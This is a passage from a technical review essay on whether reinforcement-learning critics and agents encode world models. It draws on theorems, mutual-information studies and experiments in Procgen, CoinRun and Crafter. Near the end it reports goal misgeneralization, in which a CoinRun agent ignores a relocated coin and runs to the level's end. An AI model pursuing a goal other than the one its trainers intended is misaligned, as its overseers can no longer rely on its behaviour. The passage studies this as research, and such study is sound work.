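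The evidence that an agent learned something about its environment is the accuracy of the extracted model, not its uniqueness. With at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting model, even if the values are random numbers. That model needn't be accurate or even contain valid probabilities.

P-learning doesn't involve inspecting the network's internals either. Its success means that the dynamics can be recovered once the reward is known, but not that they can be decoded from those internals or edited independently. Letcher and colleagues also haven't tested the method on very large finite environments, and their results don't cover agents that see only part of the environment's state or that learn no Q-values.

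### Inferring the dynamics from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent approximately determine the environment's dynamics, even if the agent has no Q-values. They assume a finite, fully observable environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and never chooses randomly. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and may offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

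Suppose we want to know how often the button leads to X, and the agent can now walk back to A afterwards. We offer it two ways to succeed, both with ten presses of the button. Either it reaches X at most r times, or more than r times. The agent has to commit to one with its first action, so we can see which it chooses.

If the true probability is 0.8, "at most 7" succeeds 32 per cent of the time and "at most 8" succeeds 62 per cent of the time. So a perfect agent will switch from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 8. We can infer from that switch that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 presses and a switch at 80, the range narrows to between about 0.79 and 0.80.

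An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise. For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals still determines a transition probability of 0.8 to within 0.08. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Such an agent may therefore contain almost no information about rare events.

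The result depends on goals that take several steps. If an agent only has to reach a goal with its next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices in such cases put no useful limit on any transition probability. An agent that maximizes one ordinary reward over time reveals more, but not much. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that such an agent's optimal policy provides n log m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the dynamics requires 1,900 independent probabilities.

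Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random world of this size. At every goal length tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered dynamics still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

One objection is that the theorem requires an unrealistic range of abilities. According to Letcher and colleagues, recovering the full dynamics requires competence on dn²m goals, where d is the number of sub-goals, n the number of states and m the number of actions. For a world with 20 states, 5 actions and 50 sub-goals, that is 100,000 goals. Each goal involves many steps, whereas researchers usually train agents to reach single targets. The goals are also complicated, since a choice between "at most r" and "more than r" successes in ten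 presses covers all 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reduces this requirement to goals that combine only two sequences. He also argues that the original assumptions weaken the result, because many real agents choose randomly and see only part of their environment. He extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose randomly, the extended theorem requires δ below one half and gives a less precise estimate.

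Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. The conference version's title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is true only in the sense that an agent can't be this competent unless its choices encode a world model. Like P-learning, the method requires us to know the agent's goals, which it combines with behaviour to infer the dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers rewards from behaviour and known dynamics, and neither method can infer both goals and dynamics from behaviour alone.

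Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model too, because its choices are computed from them. But their method estimates each transition probability by comparing the agent's choices under many goals. While the agent pursues one goal, its activations only have to contain enough information to choose the next action. A probe trained on those activations might therefore find no transition probabilities, even if the agent's choices across all its goals determine all of them.

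## What information does training put into a critic's representation?

To find out what a critic represents internally, researchers have to measure its activations.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the actor and critic representations of agents that play Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Each agent received only the screen image as input and trained on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps. The actor and critic either shared a network up to their output layers or had separate networks.

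After training, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the activations and several other quantities. Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information between two quantities is zero if they are independent. If a fair coin toss decides which of two rooms an agent enters, the toss and the room share one bit. Mutual information reflects any statistical relationship, including ones a simple probe would miss.

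The table gives the changes for PPO agents when the actor and critic had separate networks, relative to the shared network.

| Measure | What a high value means | Separate actor (per cent) | Separate critic (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level information | The activations reveal which training level the agent is in | −20 | +35 |
| Value information | The activations reveal how much discounted reward the agent went on to collect | +37 | +41 |
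| Consecutive-state information | The activations at one step help to identify those at the next | −96 | +324 |
| Action information | The activations before and after a step reveal which action the agent took | +23 | −48 |

Garcin and colleagues found similar specialisation in two variants of PPO. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) introduced one of these, DCPG, which updates the critic less often but with more data.

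### Why the actor and critic differ

Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. The specifications, number and order of the parts vary between levels. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

A perfect actor needs only two internal states, one for accepting a part and one for rejecting it. The internal state determines the action, so it carries as much information about the action as possible. But whether one part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so consecutive internal states carry no information about each other.

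A perfect critic needs one internal state for each possible value. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, there is no discounting, and the actor makes no mistakes. The value is then the number of parts left. A value of 3 is always followed by 2, so consecutive-state information is high. The value falls from 3 to 2 whether the agent accepts a good part or rejects a defective one, so the critic's internal states contain no information about the action. They contain some information about the level, because a value of 7 can occur only in a level with at least seven parts.

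An actor that had only the critic's internal states would perform badly. It couldn't tell whether a part was defective, so its best policy would be to reject every part, since rejecting never ends the episode. A shared network of limited size may therefore be unable to serve both the actor and the critic well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that if the critic's training dominates a shared network, its features may predict returns well but be little help in improving the policy. In Procgen, PPO with separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

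*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proposes a training method based on the same difference. The method gives the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary label for the current environment, so the critic can learn different values for different environments.

Some of the information a critic encodes about levels may be memorised. Moon and colleagues trained agents on increasing numbers of Procgen levels and compared the updates that different states would make to the critic. With more levels, an update that improved the value estimate for one state was less likely to improve the estimates for others. They interpret this as a sign that the critic was memorising states it had seen.

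### Does consecutive-state information imply a world model?

Garcin and colleagues say that the critic's representation specialises in value and dynamics. But the representations of consecutive states can share a lot of information even if the critic encodes only value, because the Bellman equation links each state's value to the next state's.

In the corridor of rooms A, B and C, the critic with a single hidden unit that outputs its activation unchanged has activations of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For both transitions, A to B and B to C, the activation before the transition determines the one after it. If the two transitions are equally common, consecutive-state information is one bit, the most any representation of them could provide. But this critic has no separate representation of which room follows which.

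Successive values are especially closely linked in the Procgen experiments, where the discount factor was 0.999. If a step gives no reward, the expected next value is only about 0.1 per cent higher than the current one, so the critic's value will change little from one step to the next unless something unexpected happens.

Two other explanations don't require a world model either. Consecutive images come from the same level, so if activations identify the level, those for one image help to identify those for the other. Consecutive images also tend to look alike. Moon and colleagues raise this problem for a network trained to recognise real transitions, which could succeed by detecting whether two states are close together, without using the action.

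The loss of action information is evidence against a world model that could be used for planning, because planning requires predicting what each action would lead to. A critic that estimates V(s) only needs predictions averaged over the actions its policy would choose. Garcin and colleagues prove that if consecutive-state information and action information both match those of the true environment state, the activations are Markov under the current policy, meaning that earlier activations and actions add nothing to predictions of the next step. In both the actor and the critic, separating the networks raised one measure and lowered the other, so neither network seems to benefit from keeping a complete state of this kind.

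A critic can represent more about actions if its training requires it. Garcin and colleagues also trained critics to distinguish real transitions from ones with the wrong next state or the wrong action. These critics captured about 99 per cent of the action information available in the images, up from about 86 per cent. The 86 per cent figure is probably too high, because the estimation method sometimes underestimates how much information the images contain.

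Researchers could test whether the critic's representation encodes a world model beyond value by comparing only states with the same value in the same level and measuring how much consecutive-state information remains. None of the four measures does this.

The changes in value information need a different explanation, because the separate actor gained 37 per cent even though nothing trained it to predict value. Garcin and colleagues found that it captured about 90 per cent of the value information in its observations, nearly the same as the shared network's 89 per cent. It gained because the observations themselves contained more information about value. The critic helps to determine which actions training reinforces, and so affects which observations the agent receives. The separate critic captured about 94 per cent of the value information in its observations, so most of its 41 per cent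 gain probably has the same cause.

When the actor and critic were separate networks, the critic had about 100 times as much consecutive-state information as the actor. Different observations can't explain this gap, because both networks processed the same images.

### How TD learning can pick up the dynamics

Theoretical work suggests that a critic's representation should contain some information about the environment's dynamics, at least in simplified settings. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) shows that TD learning can pick up information about transitions even when there is no reward.

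Suppose there are two buildings with two rooms each. At every step, the agent goes to a random room in the same building with probability 0.9 and to a random room in the other building with probability 0.1. There is no reward, so every correct value is zero, but the estimates start at random numbers. If a table stores the estimates and training makes many tiny updates, they change at the rate

dV/dt = r + γPV − V

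We can write any set of estimates as a sum of patterns that the dynamics only rescale. These patterns are the eigenvectors of P, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues, λ. For example, one pattern is 1 in both rooms of the first building and −1 in both rooms of the second. From a room in the first building, the average over next rooms is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so λ is 0.8.

During TD learning, the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to exp(−(1 − γλ)t). In Monte Carlo learning, which trains each estimate directly on the full return, every error shrinks in proportion to exp(−t). With γ = 0.9, the amounts left at t = 5 are:

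| Pattern over the four rooms | λ | Left after TD learning (per cent) | Left after Monte Carlo learning (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every room (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 61 | 0.7 |
| Buildings differ (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.8 | 25 | 0.7 |
| Rooms in one building differ (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

After TD learning, rooms in the same building have almost the same estimate, and estimates usually still differ between the two buildings, so they can be used to tell which rooms are in the same building. Monte Carlo learning shrinks the original random numbers without changing their pattern.

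With further training, all the estimates approach zero and this information disappears from the values. It could last longer in a network's features, which are the activations that feed into the output layer. In the simplest model of a critic,

V = Φw

where Φ lists each state's features and w contains one output weight per feature. TD learning changes both. If δ is the column of average TD errors, Φ changes in proportion to δwᵀ and w changes in proportion to Φᵀδ. A feature with a weight of zero therefore doesn't change.

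When rewards are rare, a critic's features may not come to encode the environment's dynamics. Lyle and Rowland point out that the critic can predict values near zero by making all its output weights small, which nearly stops its features from changing.

Frequent rewards don't guarantee useful features either. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) considers a critic with one feature that equals the correct value in every state, and an output weight of 1. Its average TD errors are zero, so training doesn't push it to represent anything else. In the two buildings, suppose one room gives a reward of 1, the other room in that building gives −1, and the remaining two give nothing. The expected value of the next room is always zero, so each room's value equals its own reward. The values would be the same if the agent jumped to any of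 the four rooms at random, so the feature doesn't encode that there are two buildings.

### Why predicting many random rewards helps

Now suppose the critic has many value heads that share the same features, each trained on a different random reward. If a reward follows one of the patterns in the table, its value function is that pattern multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). The multiplier is 10 for the same reward in every room, about 3.6 for a difference between buildings, and 1 for a difference within a building.

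A random reward usually contains some of every pattern, but its value function mainly contains the patterns with large multipliers. Two features fit many such value functions best when they represent the overall level and the difference between buildings. The dynamics make that difference important for nearly all rewards, so the features can capture it without any single reward that distinguishes the buildings.

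Tang and Munos prove a version of this result under strong assumptions. The probability of moving from one state to another must be the same in both directions, the rewards together must treat all states equally, and the output weights must adjust instantly to each change in the features. Training then never reduces

Tr(ΦᵀMΦ)

where M is the matrix of expected discounted visits, (I − γP)⁻¹, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. A higher score means that the features capture more of the patterns that M amplifies.

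Another simulation used 100 random environments with 30 states each, where moves generally weren't equally likely in both directions. The critic had two features and predicted values for one, two, four or eight random rewards. With more rewards, the median score rose faster and ended higher, and eight seemed to be enough for good features. However, two features can capture only the main patterns, while P-learning with enough goals recovers every transition probability.

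Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study a critic that predicts one value function for each state, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If training visits all states equally often and its features settle, they must span what is called an invariant subspace of P. This means that the expected features at the next step are a fixed linear function of the current features:

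PΦ = ΦB

for some small matrix B. The features then support a simple world model, which predicts how they will change under the current policy. But they don't always settle. If three states follow each other in a cycle and the critic has only two features, training keeps rotating the features indefinitely.

Even when features reflect only the dynamics, the output weights can depend on both the reward and the dynamics. Suppose one feature is 1 in the first building and −1 in the second, and the rewards are also 1 and −1. The correct output weight is about 3.6, because it combines the size of the reward with how long the agent tends to stay in a building. If the reward doubles and the policy stays the same, we can double the weight without changing the feature. But if the agent starts switching buildings more often, the weight has to change even though the reward hasn't.

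Some of these results depend heavily on their simplifications. Lyle and Rowland's main theorems assume very many value heads whose weights stay fixed. When they let the weights change in a four-room grid, with 20 heads predicting the same value function, one feature at first resembled a smooth pattern over the grid but later approached the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue, which isn't smooth.

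Tests on Atari games provide only indirect evidence, because they measured scores rather than what the features contained. Lyle and Rowland found that predicting random rewards generally helped in games with rare rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge. Tang and Munos found only a marginal improvement over a well-tuned agent across 15 games.

*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses more realistic neural networks, but in an artificial family of environments. Each episode passes through a fixed series of stages, and each stage has its own critic. Rewards and transitions depend on unknown quadratic combinations of the numbers the agent observes. A single TD update can move a critic's hidden weights towards the combination that predicts its training target. This can happen at a stage with no reward, even while the next stage's critic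 is still inaccurate.

When a stage has no reward of its own, the critic learns only those features of the dynamics that help predict the next stage's estimated value. When a stage does have its own reward, a single quadratic pattern in the target combines that reward with future value, so the theory doesn't imply that the critic represents reward separately.

### Training on rewards or on observations

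Researchers can train a network to predict observations instead of adding more rewards. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* compares this approach with reward training in TurboSens, a simulated aircraft engine. The agent receives noisy sensor readings, but the researchers know the engine's true state, so they can test how well a probe recovers it from the network's activations.

The hidden state has two parts, wear and fouling. Wear builds up slowly. Fouling is dust and deposits on engine components, and it makes the wear harder to detect. The agent can remove the fouling through maintenance.

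The study compares two ways to train the encoder, the part of the network that turns sensor readings into internal activations. The encoder trained with PPO to maximise reward tracked fouling and discarded information about wear. According to the study, this is because the policy has to respond to fouling. The other encoder was trained as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an internal summary of some observations from others, without any reward. It recovered wear better but was insensitive to fouling.

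The result fits the assembly line, where the actor needs to represent only what affects its next decision. But the result concerns an encoder trained with PPO, and the explanation is about the policy, so it doesn't show that a separate critic would also discard information about wear. If wear affected future rewards, representing it would help a critic predict returns even when the best action stayed the same.

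Training on observations doesn't guarantee a complete world model either, as the JEPA encoder's insensitivity to fouling shows. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) warns that a model can forecast engine sensors accurately from short-term regularities without representing the engine's health. Its model therefore splits the internal state into separate parts for degradation and operating conditions, with additional training objectives to keep them apart.

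In TurboSens, the best way to combine the two methods was to train the encoder with JEPA, then freeze it and train the layers above it with PPO. This agent matched the reward of one trained entirely with PPO, and its encoder retained more information about wear. Reward training couldn't remove that information from the frozen encoder, which could also be reused for other tasks. The layers trained with PPO could still mix reward and prediction.

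## What do changed observations show about a game-playing critic?

Measuring the information in a critic's activations doesn't show how the critic uses it. Researchers can learn more about this by working out which objects in an image raise or lower the value estimate, or by altering the game and recording how the estimate changes.

### Finding objects in a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates its levels at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising routes. In 2020, researchers examined a network trained on the game with PPO for around 2 billion steps. From a single image, the network outputs the probability of each action and a value estimate. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the chance that the agent will finish the level,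 with a small discount for delay.

The researchers used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. Let F(a) be the value estimate as a function of a hidden layer's activations, a. Their method, integrated gradients, scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual levels, and measures along the way how much a small change in each one would change F. The attribution of activation i is

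aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

which is the activation times its average effect. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference between the estimate and its baseline.

The analysis used the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels that respond to different visual patterns. Grouping the channels by their attributions produced directions that people could label, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value estimate, while enemies usually lowered it.

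This helped the researchers explain the agent's mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200, often because it had no memory. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another level, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for one step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

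To check their labels, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that that layer ignored one direction, then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
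| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard. But the agent with the buzzsaw direction removed still did much better than the original agent with invisible buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The edits also removed information about which objects were present. An agent that can't detect a buzzsaw can't predict a collision or assign it a low value, so this kind of edit doesn't separate reward from prediction.

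The researchers also proposed a diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. For networks trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20 per cent of the features interpretable, and the agents succeeded on 63 per cent of new levels. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 84 and 99 per cent. The judges weren't completely blind to the number of levels, and the researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, there is reason to expect readable features for objects but not for dynamics, because CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but keeps the same few rules of motion. The features in later layers did seem to be hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects.

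### Why attribution isn't enough

Suppose a network multiplies two activations, one for "coin visible" and one for "path clear". If both are 1, the value is 1, and integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to each. A network that adds half of each activation gives the same value and attributions, so we have to change the input to tell the two networks apart. If something blocks the path, the first network's value should fall to 0 and the second's to 0.5.

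Objects that always appear together cause another problem. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the end of the level should add 2 percentage points to the value, a network could add 1 for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. (Later experiments broke the link between the coin and the end of the level by moving the coin.)

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) makes a broader criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's output. It found that the conclusions people draw from these maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

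Altered games can reveal shortcuts that don't show up in ordinary play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on Atari games. Most of them simplify the game, so a lower score suggests that the agent relied on a shortcut.

Value estimates can also fail in altered states. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied agents that play Amidar, where the player earns reward by travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time. When the researchers filled in one segment in advance, an agent's total reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level, even though it had less left to do. The errors in its value estimates were small and roughly balanced around zero in normal play, but the estimates were always too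 high in states it wouldn't normally reach. Experimenters who create unusual states therefore have to consider whether a strange estimate reflects what the critic learned about the game or only that the input was unlike its training data.

### Ranking altered Crafter states

Naderi and colleagues compare the ranks of value estimates, which don't need to be accurate in absolute terms. Their procedure is:

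1. Select states with a particular property, such as a diamond in front of the agent.
2. Make several variants of each state by changing one or two elements and leaving the rest alone.
3. Use the rules of the game to predict how the variants' values should rank.
4. Run the critic on each variant, without any further training, and count a success only if the whole predicted ranking holds.

The researchers trained one PPO agent in a fast version of Crafter and studied its critic after 10 billion steps. The agent receives a symbolic description of its immediate surroundings and inventory and has no memory. They took their test states from 10,000 new episodes.

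To mine a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron, along with a table and a furnace (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*). For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues chose the moment before the agent first mined a diamond in each episode. They made four variants of this state, with or without the diamond and with or without the pickaxe, and predicted that the critic would value the one with both most highly.

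They excluded states where the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe. Otherwise, a state with no pickaxe might have a high value because rewards for both the pickaxe and the diamond seemed to be available. This removed only 21 states from the diamond test, but 3,281, about a third, from a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe.

The table lists the results, with the success rate that random values would achieve for comparison.

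| Test | States | Predicted result | Success (per cent) | Random values (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,483 | Value is highest with both the diamond and the iron pickaxe | 95.61 | 25 |
| Iron | 6,567 | Value is highest with both the iron and the stone pickaxe | 87.67 | 25 |
| Plant | 1,883 | A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.31 | 50 |
| Water | 9,473 | Nearby water adds most value when health and water levels are both low | 82.25 | 23 |
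| Food | 9,692 | A nearby cow adds most value when health and food levels are both low | 83.24 | 23 |

The critic did far better than chance, but a critic could pass the diamond and iron tests without accounting for the fact that the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. For example, a critic could start from 0.2, add 0.5 if it detects a diamond, and add 0.1 if it detects an iron pickaxe. The state with both would get the highest value, 0.8, so this critic would pass every time, even though it adds the same 0.5 for a diamond whether or not the agent can mine it. A better test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

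The water and food tests make this kind of comparison. The researchers set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9, and measured how much value visible water added in each combination. If the critic simply added a fixed amount for water, the result would be the same in all of them. At low health, water added more value when the agent was thirsty than when its water level was full in 98.47 per cent of states. Health had a less consistent effect. When the agent was thirsty, water added more value at low health than at full health in 85.63 per cent of states.

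The results also depend on the replacement objects. The researchers replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the change didn't simply remove something useful. An unripe plant may ripen later, so the plant test compares a reward now with a possible reward later. The method also worked poorly for stone, which is common. The critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone alone, although the agent needs the pickaxe to mine the stone.

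### Why useful items lower the value

The way the critic treats the inventory probably explains the stone result. In an episode that Naderi and colleagues plotted, the value estimate started high and had fallen nearly to zero by about step 300, when the agent had completed almost every achievement except mining a diamond. It rose briefly when the agent found a diamond around step 610.

The agent has no memory of what it has done, but its inventory is a partial record. An agent with a stone pickaxe must already have collected wood, placed a table, made a wood pickaxe and collected stone. Since each achievement is rewarded only once, a fuller inventory usually means less reward remains.

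The researchers took one observation from 20 per cent of the way through each episode and another from 80 per cent, then swapped their inventories. In 89.1 per cent of episodes, both observations had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one. If the values were random, this would happen in 25 per cent of episodes.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned that the world contains a limited amount of reward. This is a reasonable description of its estimates in normal play, but the altered states show that the critic estimates the remaining reward indirectly, from signs of what the agent has already done. If an experimenter gives the agent a pickaxe at the start of an episode, the agent can still earn the reward for making one, and the pickaxe makes other achievements easier. The true value may well rise, but the critic's estimate usually falls, because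 the critic can't distinguish a pickaxe the agent was given from one it made. Researchers could measure the error by letting the agent play on from the altered states and recording the reward it collects, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar.

### Why the agent walks into lava

Of the 10,000 test episodes, 69.0 per cent ended with the agent entering lava. According to Naderi and colleagues, this happens because little reward remains and staying alive can reduce the total. Hafner gave Crafter no separate penalty for death, because losing health already reduces the reward. But in the version Naderi and colleagues used, entering lava ends the episode without negative reward, whereas starvation gives a reward of −0.1 for each health point lost.

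Regaining health doesn't fully make up for losing it, because later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later adds −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, to the return. If no achievements remain, the return from full health therefore can't be positive, and may be negative.

The TD error shows how training could reinforce walking into lava. Suppose the critic estimates a value of −0.05 for the current state. Entering lava gives no reward and leads to a value of zero, so

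δ = 0 + 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05

The error is positive, so PPO makes the action more likely. With an extra penalty of −2 for death, the error becomes −1.95, which makes the action less likely.

The data partly support this explanation. Just before the agent entered lava, the value estimate was negative in 71.84 per cent of cases, and at least one of food, water and energy was at 2 or below in 99.2 per cent. The agent had full health in 57.2 per cent of cases, so it often entered lava before it had started to starve. But the estimate wasn't negative in about 28 per cent of cases, and some of the deaths may have been accidents. Lava ended 78.0 per cent of the episodes in which the agent mined a diamond and 64.2 per cent of the others. This difference could be partly because lava occurs in the mountains, where the agent also looks for ores, but an agent that has its diamond also has less reward left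 to collect.

Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with the −2 penalty. It stopped ending episodes in this way and became much better at the two hardest achievements, mining a diamond and eating a ripe plant. This shows that the reward rule matters, but it doesn't rule out accidents, because the penalty would also train the agent to be more careful near lava.

### Is this a world model?

Naderi and colleagues argue that the critic contains an implicit world model. They reason that if it had learned only correlations, a diamond would raise the value even when the agent couldn't mine it.

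However, a combination of objects can also be correlated with reward. A critic could have one hidden unit that is active only when a diamond is directly in front of the agent and an iron pickaxe is in the inventory. If that unit adds 1 to the value, it helps the critic pass the diamond test without predicting that the diamond will move into the inventory, or anything else about the next state.

The tests also don't separate dynamics from reward. In Crafter, the dynamics prevent the agent from mining a diamond without an iron pickaxe. In another game, the agent might be able to mine a diamond with its bare hands but get a reward only if it holds the pickaxe. Just before mining, the four variants could have almost the same values in both games. In general, values for one reward rarely determine the dynamics.

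The water and food tests come closer to testing prediction, because they use states from five steps before the agent drinks or eats. But TD learning can spread value back over five steps without storing what happens in between, as it did in the corridor. The researchers also found that the critic's rankings improved when the agent started to succeed at the relevant achievement, as we would expect if the critic learned from the rewards themselves.

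*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) used a different survival game, in which agents received a reward at every frame equal to how full they were. For agents that had no memory but received their fullness as an input, current fullness and the time until the next meal together explained about three quarters of the variation in the value estimate. The estimate therefore reflects both current reward and a future event, but a critic could produce such an estimate by learning to assign higher values when food looks closer.

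There is some evidence that a Crafter agent's activations contain predictions. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear probe on the shared encoder of a PPO agent. The probe identified which of the 22 achievements would come next 44.9 per cent of the time, though the median probability it assigned to the correct one was only 0.24. The agent had trained for just 1 million steps. Knowing the next achievement is also much less than knowing how each action changes the world.

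A model can predict very accurately and still represent the underlying rules poorly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and they implied different laws for different samples of data.

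### Experiments that could tell the difference

A better test would change how objects are connected without changing which objects are present. Suppose the agent has an iron pickaxe but no stone for building a bridge, and a strip of water with one gap separates it from a diamond. Moving the gap to a place that leads nowhere blocks the route but keeps the number of water and grass tiles the same. A critic that only detects combinations of objects should give both states about the same value, while one that accounts for the route should give the blocked state a lower value. Passing wouldn't be conclusive, because a critic might have learned this particular pattern from similar maps.

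A stronger test would be to change the rules and see which estimates change. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the logic, which goes back to experiments on rats in mazes. An agent that recalculates values from a model of single steps can respond at once to a change further along its route, whereas one that only stores values has to experience the route again.

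*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants see two sequences of three images, and each sequence ends with a different reward. They then see only the last two images of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they haven't seen since the swap.

Researchers could build a similar test in Crafter with two tunnels, each leading through a chamber to a different object. After ordinary training, they would swap either the objects' rewards or the chambers' exits, then train the critic only on steps that begin in the chambers. They would then check whether the critic's estimates for the tunnel entrances also swap.

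| What the critic's estimates come from | After swapping rewards | After swapping exits |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | No change | No change |
| Expected visits and separate rewards | Swap | No change |
| A model of single steps and separate rewards | Swap | Swap |

Training a neural network on the chambers could also change its estimates for the entrances just because the entrances look like the chambers, so each entrance would need to resemble both chambers equally. Even if the estimates didn't swap, the critic might contain information about the dynamics that it doesn't use to recalculate values.

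Looking inside the network could reveal such information. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw observation.

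Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the agent's plans. They built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the first push of the long route to the activations for the box's square. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent when they added random directions of similar size.

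Researchers could run a similar experiment on a Crafter critic by finding activations that predict whether the agent will reach a diamond in the next few steps, changing them, and checking whether the value estimate falls by the right amount. The Sokoban experiment measured how changing activations affected the agent's actions, so it doesn't show whether a value estimate depends on such predictions.

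## Do the critic and the policy pursue the same goal?

Researchers who know exactly which features of a game raise a PPO critic's estimate still won't know whether the agent acts on those features, because the critic helps train the actor but doesn't choose actions. A critic has a goal only in the loose sense that an agent could always move towards the states with the highest estimates. We can compare where that agent would go with where the actor goes.

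In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues made this comparison in CoinRun. During training, the coin was in its usual place by the wall at the right-hand end of the level, but in the test levels they placed it at random. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but seems to pursue something other than the training reward.

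### The wall at the end of the level

To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. (In the CoinRun agent from 2020, attribution had suggested that coins usually raised the value, but that was a different network.)

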